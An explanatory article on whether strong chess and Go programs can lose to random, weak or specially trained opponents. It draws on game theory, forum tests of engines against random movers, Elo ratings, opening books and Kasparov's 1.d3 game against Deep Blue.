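# Can a strong game-playing program lose to a random or weak opponent?

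## What a strategy guarantees against any opponent

The strongest chess and Go programs have beaten the best human players for years, and most of what people know about their strength comes from matches against other strong players. How they fare against weak players is a separate question. Many people suspect that a sophisticated plan depends on sensible replies, so nonsense could upset it. Mark Twain described a similar idea in *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), in a passage that the quotation site WIST reproduces. He wrote that the best swordsman in the world need not fear the second best, but should fear "some ignorant antagonist who has never had a sword in his hand before", because such an opponent does things the expert has not prepared for.

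Chess players tell similar stories about software. In *Crazy Chess*, Linchen (2009) described never beating a web program called Jester in serious play, then one day moving fast and without thought and winning in the endgame. One win is weak evidence, and Linchen says the last couple of moves were rational. The grandmaster Nigel Davies replied that guessed moves at least lack the systematic errors of a mediocre player, and that there is a very small chance that every guess is perfect. That is true against any opponent, human or machine, so it gives no special reason to worry about programs.

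Such stories mix different kinds of opponent. A *random mover* picks uniformly at random among its legal moves. A *weak opponent*, such as Twain's ignorant swordsman, tries to win but loses to most competent players. A *fitted adversary* is a player trained or taught to beat one particular program, the *victim*, and it may lose to almost everyone else. For a program that plays perfectly, game theory gives a single answer for all three. Real programs play imperfectly, so the answer for them depends heavily on the opponent.

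### The value of a game and the minimax guarantee

A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, which *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes as a rule that assigns a move to every possible history of the game. A plan may also include chance, as when a poker player decides to bluff with a certain hand one time in five.

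Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, introduce the theory with a small betting game. Hider puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right. Chooser names a hand and keeps what is in it. If she always says "left", he can put the coins in his right hand and she gets nothing, and always saying "right" fails in the same way. If she instead says "left" with probability 2/3 and "right" with probability 1/3, she earns an average of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 of a coin against one coin on the left and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 against two on the right. No other mixture has a better worst case, because Hider can keep her average at 2/3 by choosing his left hand with probability 2/3.

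So 2/3 is the *value* of this game, the average result each side can secure if both play perfectly. Chooser's mixture is a *minimax strategy*, one that makes her worst-case result as good as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value.

The guarantee itself takes only a few lines to prove. Call the minimax strategy x∗ and the value v. Number the opponent's fixed plans from 1 to n, and write E(x∗, j) for the average result when x∗ meets plan j. Since v is the worst case of x∗, E(x∗, j) is at least v for every j. Now let the opponent follow any strategy y at all, using plan 1 with probability y₁, plan 2 with probability y₂, and so on. Then

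E(x∗, y) = y₁E(x∗, 1) + … + yₙE(x∗, n) ≥ y₁v + … + yₙv = v,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The result against y is a "weighted average", as Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, puts it, and an average of numbers that are all at least v cannot fall below v.

Random play is one of the strategies y. A random mover could make all its random choices before the game, write down a move for every position that might arise, and then follow that list. Playing randomly is therefore equivalent to choosing a fixed plan at random. Kuhn's theorem establishes this equivalence for any game in which players do not forget what they have seen. No fixed plan can push the result below v, so a random choice among them can't either. The proof doesn't assume that the opponent plays sensibly or wants to win.

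A minimax player chooses the move with the best worst-case result, so a weak reply leaves it at least as well off as the best reply would. Suppose it must choose between a quiet move and a trap, and the opponent has four replies to each. After the quiet move, three replies draw and one loses for the opponent. After the trap, three replies lose for the opponent and one wins. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the worst case is 0 for the quiet move and −1 for the trap, so the player chooses the quiet move. Against an opponent who picks replies at random, however, the quiet move averages only 1/4, while the trap averages 1/2.

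The strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent is the *best response* to that opponent. In the coin game, a Hider who tosses a fair coin to choose his hand loses only 2/3 per turn to the minimax Chooser, but the best response, saying "right" every time, earns 1/2 × 2 = 1. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more than the value of the game a best response can win from it. The coin-tossing Hider has an exploitability of 1/3, and a minimax strategy has an exploitability of zero.

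Researchers measure exploitability because results against a fixed set of opponents can mislead. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle programs that exploit the test opponents' quirks but remain exploitable themselves. But exploitability doesn't measure how hard a winning line is to find, which matters for chess and Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They propose measuring the difficulty of finding a winning line by how much training an adversary fitted to the program needs.

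### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is 0. Against an opponent who always throws rock, a player who throws each shape with probability 1/3 ties 1/3 of the rounds on average, wins 1/3 with paper and loses 1/3 with scissors, for an average score of 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The average is also 0 against an opponent who always throws paper or always throws scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three shapes. The table also shows two less cautious strategies.

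| Strategy | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shape 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 1/2, rock 1/4, scissors 1/4 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always throws rock. Always throwing paper would beat that opponent every round, but it would lose every round to someone who always throws scissors. Favouring paper without always throwing it gives a smaller expected gain with a correspondingly smaller risk. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess article on a chess program that gives odds, uses the same game to explain that a player who exploits an opponent becomes exploitable in turn. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that best responses are most dangerous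 when the player has misjudged the opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, unlike in chess, choosing moves at random is perfect play. How weak a random opponent is therefore depends on the game.

In a lecture, Etessami asks students whether they should play the minimax strategy when they are convinced that the opponent "is an idiot". Doing so can win much less than is possible. When Timbers and colleagues set a near-perfect strategy for Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, against a badly flawed program, it won only 30% of what it could have won. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the share was 87%. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) tested an algorithm that starts carefully and shifts towards exploiting its opponent as evidence builds up. In tests, it won clearly more from weak opponents than minimax play did, while risking almost nothing.

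### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies to the average result. A player who mixes equally in rock-paper-scissors loses one round in three on average, and has a 1 in 81 chance of losing four in a row, even to a random opponent. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so a perfect player needs no randomness, and a non-random strategy that secures at least v against every fixed plan secures it in every single game. If the starting position of chess is a draw, as engine authors generally believe, a perfect player would never lose from it. When the opponent blunders, the new position has a higher value for the perfect player, and perfect play from there secures that value.

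The guarantee also requires exactly two players with opposed interests. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or go straight. The lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* give each driver 2 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. One driver going straight while the other yields is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing alone. But if the driver who was meant to yield also goes straight, the driver who followed the equilibrium gets 0 too. This blunder hurts both drivers, which cannot happen when one side's loss is the other's gain. A driver can still secure 1 by yielding, but then has no chance of getting 3. With a third player, the guarantee can fail even when the payoffs sum to zero, because one player's mistake can help the second and hurt the third.

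Real programs fail the last condition. The guarantee holds only for perfect strategies, and nobody has one for full chess or Go. doc.surf's *solving chess* describes tablebases, which store perfect play for chess endings with up to seven pieces, and reports no complete solution of the game. Timbers and colleagues cite a count of around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points for Go. In a game that large, nobody can even measure a program's exploitability exactly, because that too would require going through the whole tree of possible games.

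### How programs approximate perfect play

Programs replace the full calculation with *search*, looking ahead through possible moves and replies, and *evaluation*, estimating who stands better in a position without searching further. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) divides chess engines into two broad groups. Classical engines use minimax search, and the strongest open-source one is Stockfish. The other group combines search with learning, and the best known of these is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero.

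Minimax search lists the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies, down to some depth. The engine scores the positions at the bottom and passes the scores back up. On the opponent's turns it keeps the score that is worst for itself, and on its own turns it keeps the best. It then plays the move with the highest score. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. Once the engine has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can skip the remaining replies to that move.

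Even so, the tree grows too fast to search completely. With thirty legal moves at each turn, four moves by each side already give 30⁸ lines, about 656 billion. If the decisive event lies deeper than the search goes, the engine relies on its evaluation of the positions where the search stops. If it misjudges those positions, the search carries the error back up the tree. Choosing the highest value makes this somewhat worse, because it favors positions the engine overrates.

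AlphaZero and similar programs use *Monte Carlo tree search* with a neural network. For any position, the network estimates the result and gives each move a probability based on how promising it looks. The program then runs hundreds or thousands of simulations. Each one follows a path through the tree of possible moves, favouring moves that have a high probability or have scored well so far, with some allowance for moves it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average score of every move on the path. The program then plays the move it has visited most. Because this search is selective, it may almost ignore a move that the network gives a tiny probability, even when that move decides the game.

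The network learns from *self-play*, games against copies of itself, so it sees many positions that its own style produces and few others. Its estimates may be poor for positions unlike those it met in training, which are called *out of distribution*. More training games alone do not fix this, as *Impartial Games* (2022) found with Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps and for which mathematicians have long had a simple perfect strategy. That strategy depends on parity, whether certain counts are odd or even, so two positions that differ by a single object can have opposite values. AlphaZero-style programs had more difficulty as the board got larger, and were left with "blind spots" in which they missed the best move.

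Timbers and colleagues showed how such errors can combine into a lost game. They trained their own version of AlphaZero for Go, then trained an adversary against it, with access to the victim's move probabilities. The adversary learned to win reliably, though learning took longer when the victim searched more. It won by refusing to pass until the board was nearly full. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the victim's network gave passing such a low probability that the search rarely considered it until the end. When the search did consider passing, the network rated it a certain win, although it lost the game under the scoring rules in use. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and awarded the victim the win, so the exploit depended partly on the computer's scoring rules. A later adversary beat KataGo, a far stronger Go program, without relying on this difference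 in scoring.

In chess, the same method beat an early version of the victim but found no weakness in versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their adversary never won often enough to begin learning, so the result does not show that the later versions had no weakness.

An error in a program's evaluation does no harm until the game reaches a position the program misjudges and the opponent plays well enough to exploit the mistake. A random mover can easily reach such a position because it often plays into strange ones, but it is very unlikely to exploit the error unless a single move is enough. An adversary fitted to the program can do both because someone has searched for the error and practised exploiting it.

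### Elo ratings and circles of results

Players and programs usually describe strength by an *Elo rating*, a number from which one can predict the expected score between two players, counting a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points higher, the formula gives that player

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses a step size of 32, so a player rated 1600 who loses to one rated 1200 drops 29 points.

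Giving each player a single number ranks all players in one order, which cannot represent *non-transitivity*, a circle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when such circles exist, the long-run ratings depend on who plays whom. In a numerical version of their construction, A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C would score 75% against A, but A and C never meet. A score of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so A's rating settles 191 points above B's, and B's settles 191 above C's. The formula then predicts that A would score 90% against C, when A would actually score 25%.

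Elo can misrank players even without circles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives the case of a player who narrowly beats two rivals, one of whom crushes the other. Elo can rank the crusher first, above the player who beats it. A perfect but unambitious chess player might be underrated in the same way. In a forum discussion of optimal chess, the engine author cosmobobak compares two players. One never worsens the theoretical result but chooses arbitrarily among moves that keep the draw, while the other picks whatever scores best against the opponent at hand. The first cannot lose but makes drawing easy, and cosmobobak estimates that the two are likely thousands of Elo points apart when they play Stockfish.

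Circles are more common in some games than in others. Bertrand and colleagues describe chess and Go as mostly transitive and the video game StarCraft II as having a cyclic component. In StarCraft II, programs trained by plain self-play tended to lose the ability to beat older strategies, and AlphaStar's developers made their program train against a league of its predecessors. For chess, Sanjaya and colleagues studied more than a billion online games between humans and found the most circles at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, with fewer towards the top and the bottom. That finding covers only the styles people actually play, so it is weak evidence about a fitted adversary, which may belong to no ordinary style. Such an adversary can create a circle where there was none, in which it beats the victim, the victim beats amateurs, and the amateurs beat it.

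In chess, by contrast, ratings suggest that a random mover has almost no chance of scoring. Cosmobobak estimates that at least 4,000 rating points separate random play from anything that resembles an attempt to win. Taken literally, a 4,000-point gap gives the random mover an expected score of about one point in ten billion games, against opponents who are themselves far weaker than Stockfish. The figure is an extrapolation, because no one has ratings data that far down the scale.

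## Chess engines against an opponent that moves at random

Shannon played a few games against a random mover before there were working chess programs. He described them in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which also set out how a machine could choose moves by minimax search. He usually gave checkmate in four or five moves. In the game he printed, he aimed his queen and bishop at a pawn beside the enemy king, the random mover did not respond to the threat, and he gave checkmate on move four.

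A random mover also fails to win with an enormous material advantage. Uri Blass, a regular on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, let one keep all its pieces while he played with only a king and one pawn. He posted five such games in the thread *future of top engines* (2019), winning four and drawing one. A chess engine should easily beat an opponent this weak, but Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM CHESS* that most language models could not consistently beat a random mover.

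### Draws at depth 1

Testers who want to see an engine fail against a random mover have to weaken the engine first, usually by limiting its search depth. Programmers measure depth in *plies*, and one ply is one move by one side. At depth 1, the engine compares the positions after each of its own moves and hardly considers the opponent's replies, though many programs also search further along captures and checks.

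In the 2019 thread, Blass guessed that many engines could beat a random mover 500,000 to 0 at this depth. Another member, Zenmastur, then ran 10,000 games between Stockfish at depth 1 and a random mover, each starting with five moves from a stored table of openings. Stockfish won 9,985, drew 15 and lost none.

In March 2024, Blass tried a wider range of modern engines in *testing the random mover agianst small depths*. His longest matches were 500 games each.

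| Engine | Depth | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berserk | 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Igel | 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Clover | 1 | 499 | 1 | 0 |
| RubiChess | 1 | 499 | 1 | 0 |
| Obsidian | 1 | 499 | 1 | 0 |
| Alexandria | 1 | 498 | 2 | 0 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 1 | 498 | 2 | 0 |
| Seer | 1 | 485 | 15 | 0 |
| Caissa | 1 | 425 | 75 | 0 |
| Caissa | 2 | 467 | 33 | 0 |
| Caissa | 3 | 480 | 20 | 0 |

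In total, the engines drew 150 of 5,500 games and lost none. Both of Stockfish's draws were stalemates, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. All 15 of Seer's draws were by repetition, which ends a game when the same position comes up three times. More than 50 of Caissa's 75 draws at depth 1 were also by repetition, and most of the others were stalemates.

The random mover has to do almost nothing to get these draws. Once an engine has captured nearly everything, the opposing king has few squares left, and one careless move by the engine can cause stalemate. A search that stops after the engine's own move may not check whether the opponent has a legal reply, so it can score a stalemate as a winning position. The 2019 thread contains an extreme case from 2012. A very weak program called CPP1 had lost only one pawn, still had all its original pieces and had added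 a second queen. The random mover had only its king when CPP1 advanced a pawn and stalemated it.

A winning engine can similarly end up with a draw by repetition. If it always picks the move with the best immediate score, it may give check from one square, then another, then the first again, while the enemy king steps back and forth. MicroChess, a 1976 program, drew a completely won game this way. Often the random mover's move completes the repetition, and a one-ply search stops just before that move.

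To win, the random mover needs the engine to leave its king open to mate, and must then pick the mating move from all its legal moves. Blass estimated that the random mover would win less than once in a million games even against an engine searching to depth 1, because engines that search further after a check will usually detect a mate on the next move.

In principle, an engine can detect a stalemate by searching a second ply. It generates the opponent's replies, finds none, scores the position as a draw and prefers any move that keeps its advantage. The second ply also detects a repetition that the opponent can complete on its next move. Further plies help the engine find a checkmate instead of moving its pieces back and forth. Zenmastur guessed that six or seven plies would eliminate draws by both stalemate and repetition. Caissa's results improved with depth but were still poor at depth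 3, where 16 of its 20 draws were stalemates. Its author, Michal Witanowski, attributed the bad results at depth 1 to pruning at the root, which discarded some of the program's own legal moves before it examined them. He planned to change this but expected no real effect on ordinary games.

One forum member called all such tests "100% useless" as a measure of strength, and an engine at depth 1 does represent the full program poorly. In a league that Blass ran among weakened engines, Stockfish limited to 2,048 positions per move was rated 806 points higher than Stockfish at depth 1. An ordinary computer examines that many positions in a few milliseconds. Blass reported that engines stopped allowing these draws once they could examine enough positions.

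### The probability of a random win

No defeats in 10,000 games shows only that the chance of one is probably below 3 in 10,000. Anything smaller has to come from calculation. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30 and the length of a typical game at about 40 moves. Suppose that one particular sequence of 40 moves would beat the engine. The probability that a random mover plays exactly that sequence is

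(1/30)⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁹.

This is a lower bound on the chance of winning, because many other sequences would also win. If three of the 30 moves were good enough at every turn, the probability would be (1/10)⁴⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is ten billion billion times larger. The chance is also higher because some wins take fewer than 40 moves, and a player in check may have only one or two legal moves. The bound assumes that at least one winning sequence exists. If chess is a draw, the minimax guarantee means that none exists against a perfect player, and the random mover's chance of winning would be zero. Stockfish is imperfect, so its chance of losing is presumably above zero.

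Shannon's own estimate, given in a footnote, was a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵ that random play would win a game against Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion. He did not show the calculation, but picking the one correct move out of 30, 51 times in a row, has about that probability. The estimates of 10⁻⁷⁵ and 10⁻⁴⁰ differ only because they make different assumptions about how many moves are good enough, which nobody has counted.

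### Elo World and the rating of a random mover

Elo ratings offer another route. A contributor to *chess elo of random play*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, put random play at roughly 477. If a top engine has a rating of 3600, the gap is 3,123 points, and the formula gives the random mover an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(3123/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^7.81) ≈ 1 in 64 million.

The 477 comes from a video about Elo World, a tournament that the programmer Tom Murphy built for very weak players. He described it in a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019), the proceedings of a joke conference. Coulom (2019) recommended the paper to other chess programmers in *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines*, and several could not tell whether it was serious. One replied that Murphy often sends "interesting-but-strange research" to the conference. The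 paper does contain jokes, but the games were actually played and took tens of thousands of hours of processor time.

Murphy wanted to rate players that lose every game against normal opposition. Besides a random mover, he entered dozens of simple strategies. One plays the alphabetically first legal move, another moves its pieces as close as possible to the enemy king, and a "pacifist" avoids checkmates, checks and captures whenever it can. Worstfish uses Stockfish to evaluate every legal move and plays the worst. He also entered real engines, the strongest of which was Stockfish limited to a million positions per move.

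The real engines beat all the simple strategies, so Murphy could not measure the difference in strength from their games alone. He added 15 weakened versions of Stockfish as intermediate players. Each version plays a random legal move with a fixed probability, ranging from 1 in 1,024 to 63 in 64, and otherwise plays Stockfish's choice. Players close in strength take points from each other, so the program can estimate the gap between them and add up the gaps. Every pair of players met more than 400 times.

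| Share of moves chosen at random | Elo rating in Murphy's table |
|---|---|
| All | 439 |
| 63 in 64 | 463 |
| 3 in 4 | 752 |
| 1 in 2 | 976 |
| 1 in 4 | 1278 |
| 1 in 16 | 2020 |
| 1 in 64 | 2426 |
| None | 2644 |

Stockfish loses 218 points when one move in 64 is random, while a random player gains only 24 when one move in 64 is excellent. A single blunder can decide a game, but a good move is soon wasted if the next one gives away a piece. Single blunders decided the short upsets that Murphy printed. For example, the strategy that crowds the enemy king checkmated a version of Stockfish that made one random move in 16, just after Stockfish made a blunder that must have been random.

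Random play was not the worst strategy in the tournament. Worstfish finished at 189, the pacifist at 287 and the alphabetical player at 321.

### Why the Elo estimate is unreliable

The figure of 1 in 64 million combines ratings from two different scales. Murphy's ratings describe results within his own group of players, while 3600 comes from estimates for engines that mostly play other engines. In his table, the random mover is 2,205 points below the strongest Stockfish, which predicts an expected score of about 1 in 325,000. That Stockfish took only about a second per move, so a stronger version would be further ahead, but nobody has measured how much further on the same scale. The random mover's 477 is also not equivalent to a rating of 477 on a chess website. A person with that website rating knows how the pieces move, captures most undefended pieces, and would probably beat a random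 mover nearly every time.

Even within one tournament, a player's Elo rating depends on who else takes part. While Murphy was still adding players, the ratings often swung noticeably, especially before he had any of middling strength. He also found Elo sensitive to the starting ratings, the size of the correction after each game and the order of the games. A random mover's single win over Stockfish changes little if it comes first, when both players have the same rating, but causes a large correction if it comes last, when they are thousands of points apart. He therefore shuffled the games, repeated the calculation 19 times and took the median, which controlled the noise from ordering but not the effect of which players took part.

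The formula also assumes that odds multiply along the ladder. If each player scores 10 to 1 against the one below, the odds across eight steps are 100 million to 1. At 8 to 1 per step, they are only about 17 million to 1, so small errors grow quickly. More seriously, multiplying the odds may not work for players who are very far apart, and nobody can check this by playing games. It clearly fails for an example in the LessWrong thread, an engine that tosses a coin before each game and plays as Stockfish on heads and as Worstfish on tails. This engine would score about 50% against both a weak amateur and a master, so no single rating could describe it.

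Draws are a further problem because Elo counts two draws as one win. In Zenmastur's 10,000 games, the random mover's 15 draws gave it a score of 0.075%, or a gap of 1,250 Elo points. Someone who read that score as a chance of winning would expect seven or eight wins, but the random mover had none. At depth 1, Caissa never lost to a random mover, but its 75 draws put it only 436 points ahead.

Once an engine searches deeply enough to avoid these draws, the calculated rating gap has no upper limit, because a perfect score gives an infinite difference. One participant in *future of top engines* suggested crediting the loser with half a point. The gap is then about 1,200 points after 500 straight wins and about 2,400 after 500,000, so it depends more on the length of the match than on the players' strength.

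Draws probably pull the ratings together at the bottom of Murphy's table, because many of his weakest players had no way of finishing a game and mostly drew with one another. An early Nintendo version of the program Chessmaster, which certainly tries to win, is rated only 337 points above random play, while cosmobobak estimates the same distance at 4,000 points or more. Because these estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, the exact odds of a random win over Stockfish mean very little. They are too small to measure, and the formula cannot be used to work out how small.

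### Why random play seldom ends in checkmate

A random mover rarely wins, even against another random mover. In *Statistics on random chess games*, François Labelle simulated 29.28 billion games in which both sides moved at random. Only 15.46% ended in checkmate, split almost equally between White and Black, so each side won about one game in 13. Another 66% were drawn because neither side had enough pieces left to checkmate, 12% were drawn after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and 6.5% ended in stalemate.

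A random mover can win most easily when its opponent also moves at random, because that opponent often allows checkmate. The shortest possible checkmate, on Black's second move, requires White to expose its king with two bad pawn moves. Labelle calculated that it occurs in about one random game in 31,000. An engine avoids such positions and also captures the pieces that the random mover would need later.

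Another contributor to the LessWrong thread roughly modelled what would happen if a random mover somehow reached an ending with a king and two rooks against a lone king, which a competent beginner can win. On an open board each rook has 14 moves, 28 in all. The model assumes that one of these brings mate closer, one undoes some progress, three lose a rook and the other 23 change nothing. A move that changes something therefore has a 1/5 chance of being a step forward, a 1/5 chance of being a step back and a 3/5 chance of losing a rook.

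The contributor concluded that losing a rook is about 435 times as likely as giving mate. A model with mate four steps away reproduces that number. Let pₖ be the chance of giving mate before losing a rook, starting k steps along the way. Then

pₖ = (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ₊₁) / 5.

At the start there is no progress to undo, so a step back leaves the position unchanged and p₀ = (p₀ + p₁) / 5. This gives p₁ = 4p₀, and the same rule gives p₂ = 19p₀, p₃ = 91p₀ and p₄ = 436p₀. Mate is on the board at p₄, so p₄ = 1 and p₀ = 1/436.

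The counts are guesses, and the model leaves out moves by the random mover's own king. It also assumes that the lone king does not chase the rooks, although chasing them would hurt the random mover's chances. But the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred before the random mover became the favourite to win. So even if the random mover had a lucky streak and won most of Stockfish's pieces, it would usually still not win, because it would need a second lucky streak to finish the game.

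### Random evaluations with search

A chess program that searches with a random evaluation can play better than one that moves at random. Beal and Smith (1994) tested programs that looked ahead in the normal way but scored the final positions with random numbers. At depth 1 every move gets its own random number, so the program moves at random. As the search went deeper, the strength of play rose rapidly, even though the evaluation still took no account of piece values or king safety.

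At depth 2, minimax search scores a move by the lowest random number among the opponent's replies. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has 30 replies, the lowest averages 1/31, or about 0.03. With only five replies, it averages 1/6, or about 0.17. So the program tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few options. One ply deeper, the search takes the highest number among the program's own next moves, which favours positions where the program has many moves available.

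Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, proved a general version of this under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the tree. If one move always leaves the opponent no more choices than a second move would, and leaves the program no fewer, the search is at least as likely to select the first move. In chess, the player with more options usually has the better position, and captures, checks and pins all reduce the opponent's options. They also showed that deeper search does not always help, so the result depends on the game.

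Searching also helps a program by finding checkmates. In the TalkChess thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, Gerd Isenberg says that Beal and Smith took care to keep this from favouring the searching program, which still beat the random mover badly. Elo World offers some independent support. One of Murphy's simple strategies, which plays the move that leaves the opponent the fewest legal replies, was rated 597, among the highest of the simple strategies and 158 points above random play.

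Beal and Smith's result suggests that looking a few moves ahead would make an engine stronger than a random opponent, even if its evaluations of the resulting positions were no better than random numbers. This makes it less likely that nonsense moves could defeat an engine by creating positions it cannot judge.

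## Opening books and moves that are not in them

Chess programs have long used an *opening book*, a stored table of opening moves that the program plays without calculating. The moves come from human theory or from games between strong players, so a strange enough move by the opponent leads to a position that isn't in the table. Many players have hoped that the program would then play badly.

### How a book works

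Before each move, the program converts the position into a key, usually a number computed from where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, and looks it up in the opening book. Each entry lists one or more good moves, often with weights that set how often the program chooses each. If the program finds an entry, it immediately plays one of the listed moves; otherwise, it runs its ordinary search. Stored lines typically cover about the first ten moves, so a program switches from the book to search in almost every game, even against a grandmaster who plays standard moves.

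Opening books were standard by 1977. According to BYTE's *The Brains of Men and Machines* (1978), only two of the 16 programs at that year's second World Computer Chess Championship in Toronto played without one. Kaissa, the Soviet defending champion, had a book of 10,000 positions, and Duchess, from Duke University, had one of 3,000.

The stored moves were often better than anything these programs could find. Sports Illustrated's *Lets Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that the best programs looked about eight moves ahead and handled tactical complications well but were weak in positional judgement. An opening often offers little to capture, and the benefit of a good move may appear only many moves beyond the depth of the search.

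Books also saved time. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, or three minutes per move. A program that played ten moves instantly had four minutes for each of the other 30. The gain in depth was small, however. Even when alpha-beta pruning works as well as it can, searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by roughly the square root of the number of legal moves, which is about 5.5 for 30 moves. A third more time therefore buys about

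log(4/3) / log(5.5) ≈ 0.17

of a ply.

In a game in Toronto, CHAOS, an American program with 7,500 stored positions, met Dark Horse, a Swedish program without an opening book. Dark Horse began with 1.Nc3, a knight move for which CHAOS had no entry, so CHAOS stopped using its book and started to calculate. By White's third move the game had reached a standard position that players normally reach by moving the king's pawn first. CHAOS wasted time working out a reply because it no longer looked positions up. If it had kept checking, it could probably have returned to its book.

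According to some later accounts, Dark Horse won the game, but the crosstable in Chessprogramming Wiki's *WCCC 1977* shows a draw. Dark Horse finished with two points from four games, level with four other programs, at least three of which had books. Four games are too few to measure the value of a book, but Dark Horse could clearly compete without one.

### An odd first move, step by step

Suppose White opens with 1.Na3, which puts a knight on the edge of the board, and the program's book has no entry for the resulting position. The program has no stored reply and must spend time thinking, but it examines its 20 legal replies with the same search and evaluation it uses in any other position. That evaluation favours active pieces and pawns in the centre, so the program will probably choose a sensible developing move.

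A program that had only an opening book would have no reply to a move outside it, like Twain's master swordsman, who has practised answers only to proper attacks. Adding entries wouldn't solve this. Suppose the program stores one reply to each position and the opponent has about 30 moves at every turn. To answer every sequence of three moves by the opponent, it needs about 30³ = 27,000 entries, which is more than Kaissa had. For ten moves it needs 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion.

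A random mover leaves any book almost immediately, so it plays nearly the whole game against the program's search.

### Kasparov's 1.d3 against Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, made the best-known attempt to escape a book in his six-game match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in May 1997. Each side had won a game when Kasparov opened the third with 1.d3, moving the pawn in front of his queen one square instead of the usual two. He hoped the computer would play the opening badly without stored moves to follow.

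Creative Computing (1977) reported that David Levy, in a 1970s exhibition against several programs at once, tried to take them "out of book" as soon as possible. He also kept the play slow and closed to target weaknesses in their search. In 1984, Levy used 1.d3 in a match he won against the program Cray Blitz.

But Deep Blue depended less on its book than those earlier programs did. The book held only a few thousand positions, and IBM's team had supplemented it with an *extended book*, which the system derived automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. The extended book covered several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves and rated the moves that grandmasters had played in each. A move rated higher if many players had chosen it, especially strong players in recent games, if it had led to good results, and if commentators had approved of it.

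Deep Blue first checked the ordinary book and played any move it found there. Otherwise it consulted the extended book, turned the ratings into bonuses and penalties, and then searched. It skipped this search and played a move from the extended book only when the move's bonus was unusually large. The largest bonus was worth half a pawn. If the search rated one move at 0.20 pawns and another at 0.10, a bonus of 0.17 would raise the second to 0.27, and Deep Blue would prefer it. In a position that no grandmaster had reached, there would be no bonuses, and Deep Blue would play the first move.

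In the second game of Deep Blue's 1996 match against Kasparov, a configuration error disabled the computer's ordinary opening book. Its extended book still guided it along known theory through move 13, after which Kasparov played a new move. Deep Blue had a respectable position at that point but eventually lost.

In the 1997 game, Deep Blue answered 1.d3 by advancing its king's pawn two squares. It then developed both knights and castled on move six, two moves before Kasparov did. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), Kasparov still built a dominating position quickly, and many experts thought Deep Blue was close to serious trouble. He then sacrificed a pawn, the players exchanged queens, and he never had serious winning chances again. The game ended in a draw after 48 moves.

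Kasparov did get a promising position, but 1.d3 may not be the reason, since he also gained an advantage at some stage of games 1, 4 and 5, which began with more common first moves. 1.d3 also gave away some of the small advantage White usually has from moving first, and it took Kasparov out of much of his own opening preparation as well as Deep Blue's book. Schaeffer and Plaat list poor opening choices among the reasons Kasparov lost the match, because he did not aim for the positions in which he was most comfortable.

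This kind of sacrifice can work against a person. The blogger apriiori writes in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* that an elite player may choose an opening that worsens their position by as much as 0.3 pawns if the opponent is unlikely to have prepared for it. A surprised person has to solve unfamiliar problems with the clock running. Deep Blue had to calculate for most of the game anyway, so an unexpected opening only made it start earlier.

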